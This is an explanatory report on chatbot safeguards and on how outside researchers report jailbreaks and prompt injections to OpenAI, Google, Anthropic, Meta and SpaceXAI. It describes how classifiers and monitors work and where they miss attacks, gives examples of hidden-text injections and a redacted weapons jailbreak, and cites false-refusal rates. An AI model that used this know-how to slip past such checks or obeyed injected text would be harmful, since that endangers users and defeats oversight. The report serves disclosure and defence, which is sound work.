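# How academic research on chatbot safeguards reaches the products of OpenAI, Google and other developers

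## Chatbot safeguards and the researchers who study them

A chatbot safeguard is any measure that keeps a deployed chatbot from giving harmful help or acting against its user. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) decide which safeguards their own products have. Researchers at universities, non-profit institutes and security firms, along with hobbyists, look for ways around these safeguards and design new ones. The companies own the models, the servers and the user accounts, so a university's finding protects users only once a company acts on it.

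The companies have reason to want the help. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report faults in AI systems, that developers cannot find every critical fault themselves, especially when customers use a system in settings they had not considered. Outside researchers have no product to protect, and they add expertise the company lacks.

### The path of one message

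*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that major developers and safety researchers have converged on layered safeguards, some in the model, some in the application around it and some in the monitoring of its use. An attacker who gets past one layer still has to get past the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable released model, describes one set of these layers in detail. Suppose a biology student asks ChatGPT, running on Astra, to search the web for why her yeast culture keeps dying and to suggest a remedy.

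A chatbot can answer the same question differently depending on the user's account. OpenAI applies tighter limits to users it believes may be under 18, and it lets vetted organisations apply for help with sensitive biology or security work that it withholds from everyone else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts assessed as higher risk.

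A safety classifier, a separate model that examines inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful, then checks the message. OpenAI's version has two tiers. A fast classifier sends conversations that touch on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity to a slower model, which compares the chatbot's response with a list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. The student's yeast question may well count as biology, but no remedy for a dying culture belongs on the list, so the student notices nothing. This saves money because the slower model processes only part of the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system built at Anthropic that sent about a tenth of the traffic to the second stage.

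The chatbot's main model is also a layer, since its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. OpenAI keeps this training separate from that of the classifiers so that the model and the classifiers are less likely to fail on the same inputs. Refusal training can also make a model turn away harmless requests, such as the yeast question. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called a false refusal. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe prompts, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rate of avoiding false refusals fell from 98.9% to 97.8%.

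More checks run while the model is generating its answer. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI monitors the numerical activity inside the model. If the pattern resembles activity that precedes harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. Cunningham and colleagues use what they call an exchange classifier, which reads each stretch of the answer together with the question, because an answer that looks harmless by itself can look harmful once the question is known.

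The student also asked for a web search, so the model has to use tools, and limits on those tools determine what it can reach. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables features such as live browsing and file downloads. Another monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause the conversation. This monitor runs while Astra works and does not approve each step in advance, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

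Monitoring continues after the conversation ends. An account that crosses a risk threshold goes to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and OpenAI can then restrict, suspend or ban it. One question about yeast will not cross the threshold, but a long series of questions drifting towards dangerous organisms might.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. If a school gives its pupils a homework helper that is instructed never to write a whole essay, a pupil who finds a phrasing that makes it write one anyway has jailbroken it. If the same phrasing also makes it do other forbidden work, such as solving his equations and finishing his translation, he has a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Universal jailbreaks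 worry developers most because an attacker who finds one can reuse it for many requests.

Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in how wide a range of requests it must work on. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in one field, and their own tests used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses the term more loosely, for jailbreaks that can work on many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each. A company's statement that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless readers know which questions the testers asked and how detailed an answer had to be to count.

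In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and these make the model act against its user. For example, a restaurant might add text to its web page, invisible to human visitors, instructing AI assistants to rank it above its rivals. A user who asks for a fair comparison of restaurants then gets a biased one. OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection. It uses "direct" for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak.

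### What an outsider can see and change

A university researcher with an ordinary account chooses the prompt that enters this chain and reads the answer or block notice that comes out. Through the API, the interface programmers use to connect their own software to a model, she can also write developer instructions and add her own filters around the model. She has no access to the refusal training, the company's classifiers, the thresholds at which they block, or the later review of accounts.

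OpenAI gives its chosen testers much more access than ordinary users get. Its own staff could see Astra's private reasoning and the internal policies behind the safeguards when they attacked the model. Four private firms, hired to look for jailbreaks, got feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguard stack. OpenAI says this let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary product access would have allowed.

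Without that feedback, an outsider who gets a harmful answer knows that the whole stack of safeguards failed, but not how close any one layer came to stopping it. An outsider who gets a refusal may be unable to tell whether the model or a classifier was responsible. The company can test the layers separately. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An ordinary account does not give access to the models without those safeguards.

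Testing a chatbot's safeguards may change them. Several hundred harmful requests from one researcher look much like an attack in account monitoring, and if the company responds by tightening the limits on her account, she is no longer measuring the safeguards that other users get. Results can also depend on the interface. OpenAI does not run its monitor of the model's reasoning and actions on one of its older programming interfaces, so a result obtained there may not hold in ChatGPT.

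Defences are even harder to test from outside. A new classifier has to catch attacks without blocking ordinary users, and only the company has those users' messages. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, ran their finished system on real traffic without letting it intervene, and found that it would have done so 0.05% of the time. A university team has to use public collections of conversations or build an imitation of the product. *STACK* (2025), for instance, studies an open-source pipeline modelled on Anthropic's proprietary one. Such work can expose a weakness in the general design, but someone with access to the original has to check whether it has the same weakness.

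### Handing over a flaw, handing over a defence

Academics can tell a company about a flaw or offer it a defence. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any set of conditions that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if nobody intended or suffered harm. Jailbreaks and prompt injections expose flaws, and so do many ordinary software bugs. A defence is a training method, classifier or design that would make some class of attack harder.

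A flaw report is a request for a repair. TechRadar reported, for example, that the security firm Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode through a flaw in how ChatGPT displayed previews of web code, and that OpenAI patched the flaw on its own servers. The request was for a specific repair, and someone at the company could tell when it was done. Companies also have channels for such requests, including bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope.

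To adopt a published defence, a company has to change how it builds its product. It must retrain the model or add another classifier to check every message, and accept the extra computing and false refusals that result. There is usually no deadline for this work, whereas a company has a reason to repair a flaw quickly, because users are in danger if the flaw becomes public first.

The Anthropic paper contains both an attack and a defense. Cunningham and colleagues first attacked the company's previous generation of classifiers and found two classes of attack that got past them, which outsiders could also have done. They then replaced the old classifiers with a new system that draws on Claude's internal activity. No university could have built that system and tried it on Claude without the company's cooperation.

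### Coordinated disclosure

When researchers find a flaw, they and the companies can borrow a procedure from software security called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988 and describes the practice in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

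CERT/CC divides the process into six phases, adapted from an international standard. A researcher discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor (the company that makes the product) or, if necessary, to a third-party coordinator. An analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others (triage). The vendor develops and tests a remedy. The parties then announce the flaw and the remedy together, typically in a public notice called an advisory, and the remedy goes out to affected systems.

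The embargo is the agreed period between the report and the advisory, during which the flaw stays secret. Its length has long been disputed. According to an archived ZDNet report, *CERT to disclose software flaws*, one researcher gave Microsoft 24 hours before going public, and CERT/CC tried to calm the dispute with a 45-day wait, after which it would issue its advisory and name the finder. BSA, a trade association of software companies, says researchers typically hold back until the vendor has developed, tested and released a remedy. A fixed wait puts pressure on a slow vendor, whereas an embargo that lasts until the remedy ships lets the vendor control the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call coordinated disclosure a hard-won compromise and stress that it prevents any single vendor from suppressing a finding indefinitely.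 Both have reported jailbreaks to AI companies and are critical of how those companies respond.

Chatbots suit the procedure better than most software in one respect. CERT/CC observes that companies that run their software as an online service, as developers of hosted chatbots do, can often get a fix to most customers quickly. The Lockdown Mode repair reached customers this way. However, that flaw was in conventional code, and flaws in a model's behaviour fit the procedure less well.

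Software triage relies on the analyst seeing what the finder saw, but a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, so an analyst who tries a reported jailbreak once and gets a refusal has learned very little. Even rare failures become likely over many tries. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that at least one of *n* tries works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Astra withstood 99.79% of the indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's automated tests, so *p* was 0.21% on average. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries and about an 88% chance in a thousand. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and some attacks are much better than others, but they explain why OpenAI counts a model as successful in its tests of long conversations only if it resists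 every attempt in a given budget. The product also changes over time. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

A fix for a model is also rarely complete. Correcting a faulty line of code can often close a hole for good, but training a classifier to recognise one jailbreak only makes that jailbreak, and perhaps similar ones, harder to use. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use it, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026); the rest presumably still succeed.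 OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model based on deep learning, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Google has said that such problems need long-term work across disciplines, which is part of its case against handling jailbreaks through disclosure programmes at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They are probably right that a company can do something quickly. But if an embargo lasts until the flaw is fixed, it remains unclear what "fixed" would mean, and somebody has to decide how many attempts may still succeed before the finder can publish.

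Finally, one flaw often affects the models of several companies. The same happens in software, where CERT/CC has long coordinated fixes among vendors that share a faulty component. Chatbot makers, however, may share a weakness without sharing a component that one of them could repair for the rest. CERT/CC had met this difficulty earlier, with a weakness common to a whole family of machine-learning systems. Longpre and colleagues found that the companies and organisations that receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to write to each affected company separately. Each company then fixes its own model at its own pace. If researchers publish when the first company has finished, their paper can give users of the other companies' models a working attack.

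## The reporting channels of each company

Anyone who finds a flaw in a chatbot has to work out what kind it is before reporting it, because the companies sort reports by kind. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI all pay outsiders who report conventional security bugs, such as a fault that lets one user read another's conversations. For flaws in how a model behaves, the right channel depends on the company, the harm involved and sometimes whether the company has admitted the finder to a private programme.

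### OpenAI

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty covers vulnerabilities in its software and pays far more than its other programmes. It opened in April 2023 and had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, when OpenAI raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. The company has since raised its ordinary rates. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* gives a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in a core product, such as ChatGPT or the API, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. Bonuses for high-quality reports and for members of a loyalty scheme can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI particularly wants reports to include a reliable proof of concept, a working demonstration of the bug that helps engineers isolate the fault and see what an attacker could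 do.

A harmful answer from ChatGPT does not normally qualify for OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which is hosted on Bugcrowd. In the July 2024 version of the rules, OpenAI excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they also had a verifiable effect on the security of a service the programme covers. OpenAI explained that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that someone can fix directly, and that they often need substantial research. It asked people to report them on a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

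In March 2026 OpenAI opened another public programme for some of the cases this left out. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) invites reports of harmful actions by its agents (products that browse the web or carry out tasks on a user's behalf), leaks of its proprietary information, and ways round account controls such as suspensions. It accepts reports of prompt injection if the attacker's text takes over a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or reveal the user's sensitive information. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for severe issues that can be reproduced consistently.

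The prompt injection must also work at least 50% of the time. This rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating reports they cannot reproduce, but it measures danger poorly. An attacker who emails a thousand people an injection that works 10% of the time can expect to succeed against about a hundred of them, yet the injection would fall well below the threshold. The rule is also hard to apply near the threshold. If an injection works exactly half the time and an analyst tries it ten times, there is about a 38% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times.

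OpenAI's detailed rules seem less strict than its announcement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes them as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not due to chance. It found that the programme had made only six awards, and that the average award over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post dates the programme's start to July 2025, well before the public launch, so the six awards may cover a longer period than the launch date suggests. It suggests that OpenAI's systems are probably robust already, but also raises the possibility that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and why, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation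 is right.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its Safety Bug Bounty. Its example is a jailbreak that makes a model use rude language or repeat information easily found with a search engine, but the exclusion also covers serious jailbreaks. OpenAI runs private programmes for some of the serious ones. Researchers join these programmes by invitation or application and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

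The private programmes have concentrated on biology. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), participants attacked ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks. The company offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was in scope.

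A jailbreak can fall short of this standard and still be dangerous. If a prompt gets a full answer to any given question 80% of the time, and success on one question is independent of success on the others, it will get all five answered in only about a third of runs (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion.

In July 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 competition into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). Applications no longer close on a fixed date. The announcement names GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, as the first model covered and says that OpenAI will tell its researchers about later changes of scope, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a jailbreak of Astra would earn the reward.

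### Google

Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. An older programme had covered its AI products since 2023, and Google had already paid more than $430,000 for reports about them. Under the new programme, the reward depends on what the attack does and which product it affects, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. An attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, such as Google's AI Studio. An attack that extracts sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in a flagship or standard product and up to $10,000 in Google's other AI products.

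Google pays less for other categories, with a limit of $5,000, according to Particle News, for reports of flaws that let an attacker steal a model's parameters, get help with a phishing attack or tamper with the context another user's assistant relies on. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes one form of such tampering, in which a calendar invitation causes the recipient's assistant to take actions the recipient never intended. Google also multiplies rewards for quality and novelty, so a single report can earn up to $30,000.

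Coverage of the programme appears inconsistent on prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks and "alignment issues", but Particle News gives an indirect prompt injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home as a qualifying example. Both can be right if Google pays for the damage an injection causes rather than for the injection itself. Google would then probably pay nothing for a report of hidden text on a restaurant's web page that only biases Gemini's recommendation, but could pay thousands of dollars for a report of similar text that opens the user's front door.

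Google says that a reward programme is not "the right format" for jailbreaks, because it intends the programme for security vulnerabilities and abuse. It had given fuller reasons a year earlier in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its effect on users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, in which case Google could never eliminate them all.

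The argument about sessions works for rude language but not for weapons, because a weapon would harm people outside the chat. Duplicates are an administrative problem, but OpenAI and Anthropic have made it manageable by setting fixed questions and paying only for the first universal jailbreak or a novel one. The endless supply of jailbreaks is a good reason not to promise a reward for every one, but a weaker reason to turn away the worst, which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for even though their models face the same problem.

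In 2024, Google said that researchers kept asking it to include jailbreaks in the programme. It planned grants for selected researchers to study them, partly to find ways of measuring their impact and recognising duplicates. Jailbreaks were still excluded in 2025. The Effective Altruism Forum post, which describes the 2026 rules, gives the same exclusion and the same $20,000 maximum before multipliers.

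Google directs people who find a jailbreak to the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. Users can also report a response as unlawful in their country, on a form that warns that Google may take no action. Neither tool has a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak, so a researcher with a universal jailbreak can only report its results one response at a time.

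In-product reports have an advantage over email because a button attached to the response can collect the details of the model and context that staff need to reproduce a problem. Google said in its 2024 review that even a well-written report with a clear screen recording was sometimes not enough. But a thumbs-down on a single answer does little to show Google what else the same method can do.

### Anthropic

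Anthropic runs two jailbreak programmes on nearly opposite terms. The one for biological weapons is closed. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers apply to the company, sign a non-disclosure agreement and then submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, another bounty platform. Once accepted, they may report at any time. They also get free access, for authorised testing only, to a version of Anthropic's most advanced model with the live classifiers in place, so they do not have to risk restrictions on an ordinary account.

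Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers, the family of safety classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues worked on. It gives participants a set of harmful biological questions and bases the payment on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Anthropic judges this with an internal rubric, so participants cannot work out in advance how much a jailbreak will earn.

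Anthropic's reward has risen while the range of subjects has narrowed. In August 2024 the company offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that got past a then-unreleased version of its classifiers, again covering all four kinds of weapon. The 2026 rules name only biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the current bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic as covering all four, but neither company's 2026 terms mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

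Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is open to everyone. The company announced it in July 2026, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 after a suspension that the US government had reportedly prompted (Quartz, 2026). Security researchers can submit jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers do not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic does not pay them.

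Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risk does, because the suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it could handle cyber jailbreaks credibly. The timing supports this view. Another possible explanation is that security researchers are used to publishing their findings after a fix, whereas detailed answers about biological weapons remain dangerous after the company has blocked the jailbreak that produced them. That would justify keeping the answers secret, but it would not explain why only accepted applicants can use the biology programme.

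Anthropic has also published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, but its biology rubric remains private. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero overall. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find Log4Shell, a 2021 software vulnerability that every scanner now detects. To get a high grade, a researcher therefore has to show both that the model failed to refuse and that its output was useful to an attacker.

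Researchers outside both programmes can report jailbreaks to Anthropic by email. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its scope but welcomes reports of them at a separate address, with enough detail for staff to replicate the problem. The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's public security bounty do much the same but give a different address. This weakens Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely, though they are right that it is not much of a procedure. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks, which its policy does not count as vulnerabilities.

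Anthropic's security bounty covers the company's infrastructure and code. Each report must include steps to reproduce the bug and a working proof of concept. If several people report the same bug, Anthropic pays only the first. It may close theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or written by AI.

### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta accepts reports about its language models if they demonstrate a privacy or security problem, such as a way to extract training data. Its general bug bounty covers its chatbot, Meta AI, and pays at least $500 for each report that earns a reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the companies that explicitly exclude jailbreaks. Meta's published scope does not use the word "jailbreak", but a jailbreak that only produces harmful text would be unlikely to count as a privacy or security problem.

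In early 2026, xAI (now SpaceXAI) offered rewards ranging from $250 for a minor security bug to $20,000 for a critical one. A report had to show a reproducible effect on security, and a video alone was not enough. The company asked researchers to email jailbreaks and prompt injections to its safety team, but did not mention a reward for these.

Barton-Cooper had used that email address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful responses, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI says in *Trust & Safety* that it takes every report seriously, and one case is not enough to judge how it treats the others. Its staff may have acted on this report without writing back. But someone who reports a flaw and hears nothing cannot tell whether it is still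 open, and needs to know that before deciding what to publish.

The table compares each company's reporting channels. "Anyone" means that a researcher can use the channel without first being accepted into a private programme, although other conditions may apply.

| Company | Channel | Who may submit | What it covers | Evidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security Bug Bounty | Anyone | Vulnerabilities in software and services | Reliable proof of concept preferred | Base up to $100,000; up to $172,000 with bonuses |
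| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Harm through agents, proprietary leaks, evasion of account controls | Prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI | Bio Bounty Program | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Must defeat OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | Up to $50,000 |
| OpenAI | Form for model issues (2024 rules) | Anyone | Harmful or faulty model responses | No fixed standard | None |
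| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Anyone | Attacks that alter accounts, leak data or cause other security harm | Verifiable security exploit | Base up to $20,000; up to $30,000 with multipliers |
| Google | Feedback inside products | Any user | Harmful content, including from jailbreaks | A label on the response | None |
| Anthropic | Security bounty | Anyone | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Working proof of concept | Paid; amount varies |
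| Anthropic | Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Detailed answers to Anthropic's questions | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Graded on a draft public scale | None |
| Anthropic | Email | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other safety issues | Enough detail to replicate | None promised |
| Meta | Bug bounty | Anyone | Privacy and security flaws, including in language models | Demonstrated security or privacy risk | $500 or more |
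| SpaceXAI | Security bounty | Anyone | Security bugs | Reproducible effect on security | $250 to $20,000 |
| SpaceXAI | Email | Anyone | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | No fixed standard | None promised |

### Where three findings would go

Suppose a doctoral student discovers a universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with biological weapons from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. She can apply to the private biology programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which might pay her up to $50,000 and $35,000 respectively. She does not know whether her jailbreak will qualify, because Anthropic shares its test questions only with people it has accepted and OpenAI tests against its own challenge. If either company turns her down, she can still report the jailbreak through OpenAI's form, if it still exists, or Anthropic's email address. To report it to Google, she can use only the feedback buttons.

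These answers would change if the finding were slightly different. If the jailbreak worked for chemical weapons but not biological ones, it would probably fall outside both private programmes, and she could use only the form and the email address. If it produced cyberattacks with Fable 5, Anthropic would accept it through its open programme but would not pay for it. A method that worked on only one dangerous question could not win the main reward from either company, however harmful the answer.

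Now suppose she finds that an email with hidden instructions can make an assistant send the recipient's private messages to a stranger. OpenAI accepts this in its Safety Bug Bounty if it works at least half the time, and might accept a less reliable version if the impact is high. Google classifies it as sensitive data extraction and pays up to $15,000 if it affects a flagship product. This finding is much easier to assign to a reporting channel than the jailbreak because it has a clear victim and a specific harm, even though in both cases a model follows instructions it should not have followed.

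It is less clear where to report the same finding at Anthropic. The company's security bounty excludes problems with "model content and responses" and does not mention prompt injection. Anthropic does welcome bounty reports of ways to run commands in Claude Code, its programming assistant, without the required request for permission, but it warns that many will be duplicates because it is already working on a general fix. The student would therefore have a better case if the email made Claude bypass a permission check than if Claude misused access the user had already granted. She could also send the report to Anthropic's address for safety issues, but the company promises no reward there.

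Her third finding is a design for a classifier that catches many jailbreaks with few false refusals. None of the three companies has a regular channel for it. OpenAI came closest in its July 2024 Bugcrowd rules, where it said it might reward academic safety research in very limited cases, with papers sent by email. Its 2026 announcements of the safety and biology programmes do not repeat the offer. Google planned grants for selected researchers to explore jailbreaks and other flaws outside its programme, but these were not a way to submit a finished defence. Anthropic invites feedback by email on its cyber safeguards and its severity scale, so the student could write in about a cyber classifier, but the company does not promise to test what people send.

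A researcher might submit a defence as part of a report on a flaw. Anthropic asks people who report technical vulnerabilities to include any fixes they recommend, and OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". These provisions suit a change to one permission check or filter better than a new classifier, which is hardly a discrete step. Meta is blunter than the others and closes suggestions for improving a feature as invalid because they do not describe a security bug.

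## Reporting one flaw to several companies

Suppose the doctoral student finds that her biological-weapons jailbreak works on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. None of the four companies passes reports on to the others by default, so she has to tell each one herself. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. They attribute this partly to competition.

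A company may also not realise that a flaw reported to it affects other companies' products. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, technical director of threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, says that people who spot a problem in one model are not checking other vendors' products for the same weakness. The student did check, and so has four reports to file.

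### One jailbreak, four reports

A researcher who wants to report one jailbreak to several companies first has to find out where each one accepts it. In January 2026, OpenAI had a public form for harmful content with 12 to 15 fields, six to nine of them required. Anthropic and SpaceXAI take jailbreaks by email, so the researcher has to guess which details their staff need. Google offers only its feedback buttons, so the researcher can only rate the responses thumbs-down.

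A researcher reporting a jailbreak to four companies has to run and record her tests four times, because each company will want to see it working on its own model, with the version and the means of access. She must also decide how much of the dangerous output to include. Redacting it, as Barton-Cooper did in his report to xAI, keeps weapon instructions out of an inbox whose security she cannot check, but staff then have to reproduce the result before they can judge how serious it is.

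The private programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic might pay the researcher, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether the programmes' non-disclosure terms allow participants to warn other affected companies. If she signs first, she may not be allowed to tell Google and SpaceXAI about the flaw. She can avoid this by writing to all four companies before signing anything, but she should check that she can still claim a reward.

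She also needs one publication date that suits all four companies. Suppose the companies work independently and each has an 80% chance of finishing its fix within 45 days, the wait that CERT/CC introduced for software. The chance that all four finish in time is 0.8^4, or about 41%. She will probably have to choose between extending the embargo for the slowest company and publishing while its users are still exposed. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know a reporter's publication plans to set priorities. Only Google's bounty form and CERT/CC's form collect this information, so she has to raise the subject with the other companies herself.

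The bounty forms are better suited to her other finding, the email that makes an assistant send private messages to a stranger. But the forms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had 17 or 18 compulsory fields between them, and she would still have to email SpaceXAI. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher notifying a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

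### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared twelve prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. AI companies run four of them, and the other eight cover any company's products. They examined most of the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since. In the table, "coordinates" means the organisation has a process for sharing reports with others, such as affected companies or governments.

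| System | Compulsory fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, bounty form | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| Google, AI bounty form | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, vulnerability form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
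| MITRE ATLAS, a register of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC, a register of AI incidents and controversies | 9 | 10 | No | No |
| OECD reporting framework | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |

The study identifies five problems in the design of these systems. The first is that they are hard to find. Many AI researchers did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even more were unaware of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Those who found a channel were often unsure whether they could stay anonymous or publish, and who else would see their report. Only three of the twelve systems allow anonymous reports, and nine have some route to public disclosure.

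A flaw may also fall outside the scope of a company's bounty programme. Google, for instance, divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts reports on three of them. Reporting systems classify flaws and harms differently, so a reporter cannot copy the categories from one form to the next.

The amount of information they collect varies even more, from seven fields on OpenAI's bounty form to 53 on MITRE's. A short form saves the reporter time, but the analyst may have to write back for missing details, and anonymous reporters may be impossible to reach.

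Eight of the twelve systems have a process for sharing reports, including three that belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But the count makes coordination look better than it is in practice, because a company with a disclosure policy can count as coordinating even if it has never sent a jailbreak to a rival. OpenAI has two forms, and its content form, which covers harmful answers, has no process for sharing reports.

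The last problem is that evidence of a flaw may be illegal to possess. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a researcher who saves the image as evidence or attaches it to a report may be committing an offence. Only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on this. Google directs such cases to a separate form for illegal content.

The survey covers what the forms collect and what the organisations say they do with reports. The researchers did not submit test reports and track what happened to them, so their counts cannot show which system gets flaws fixed. The sample leaves out Meta and xAI.

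### One report for several recipients

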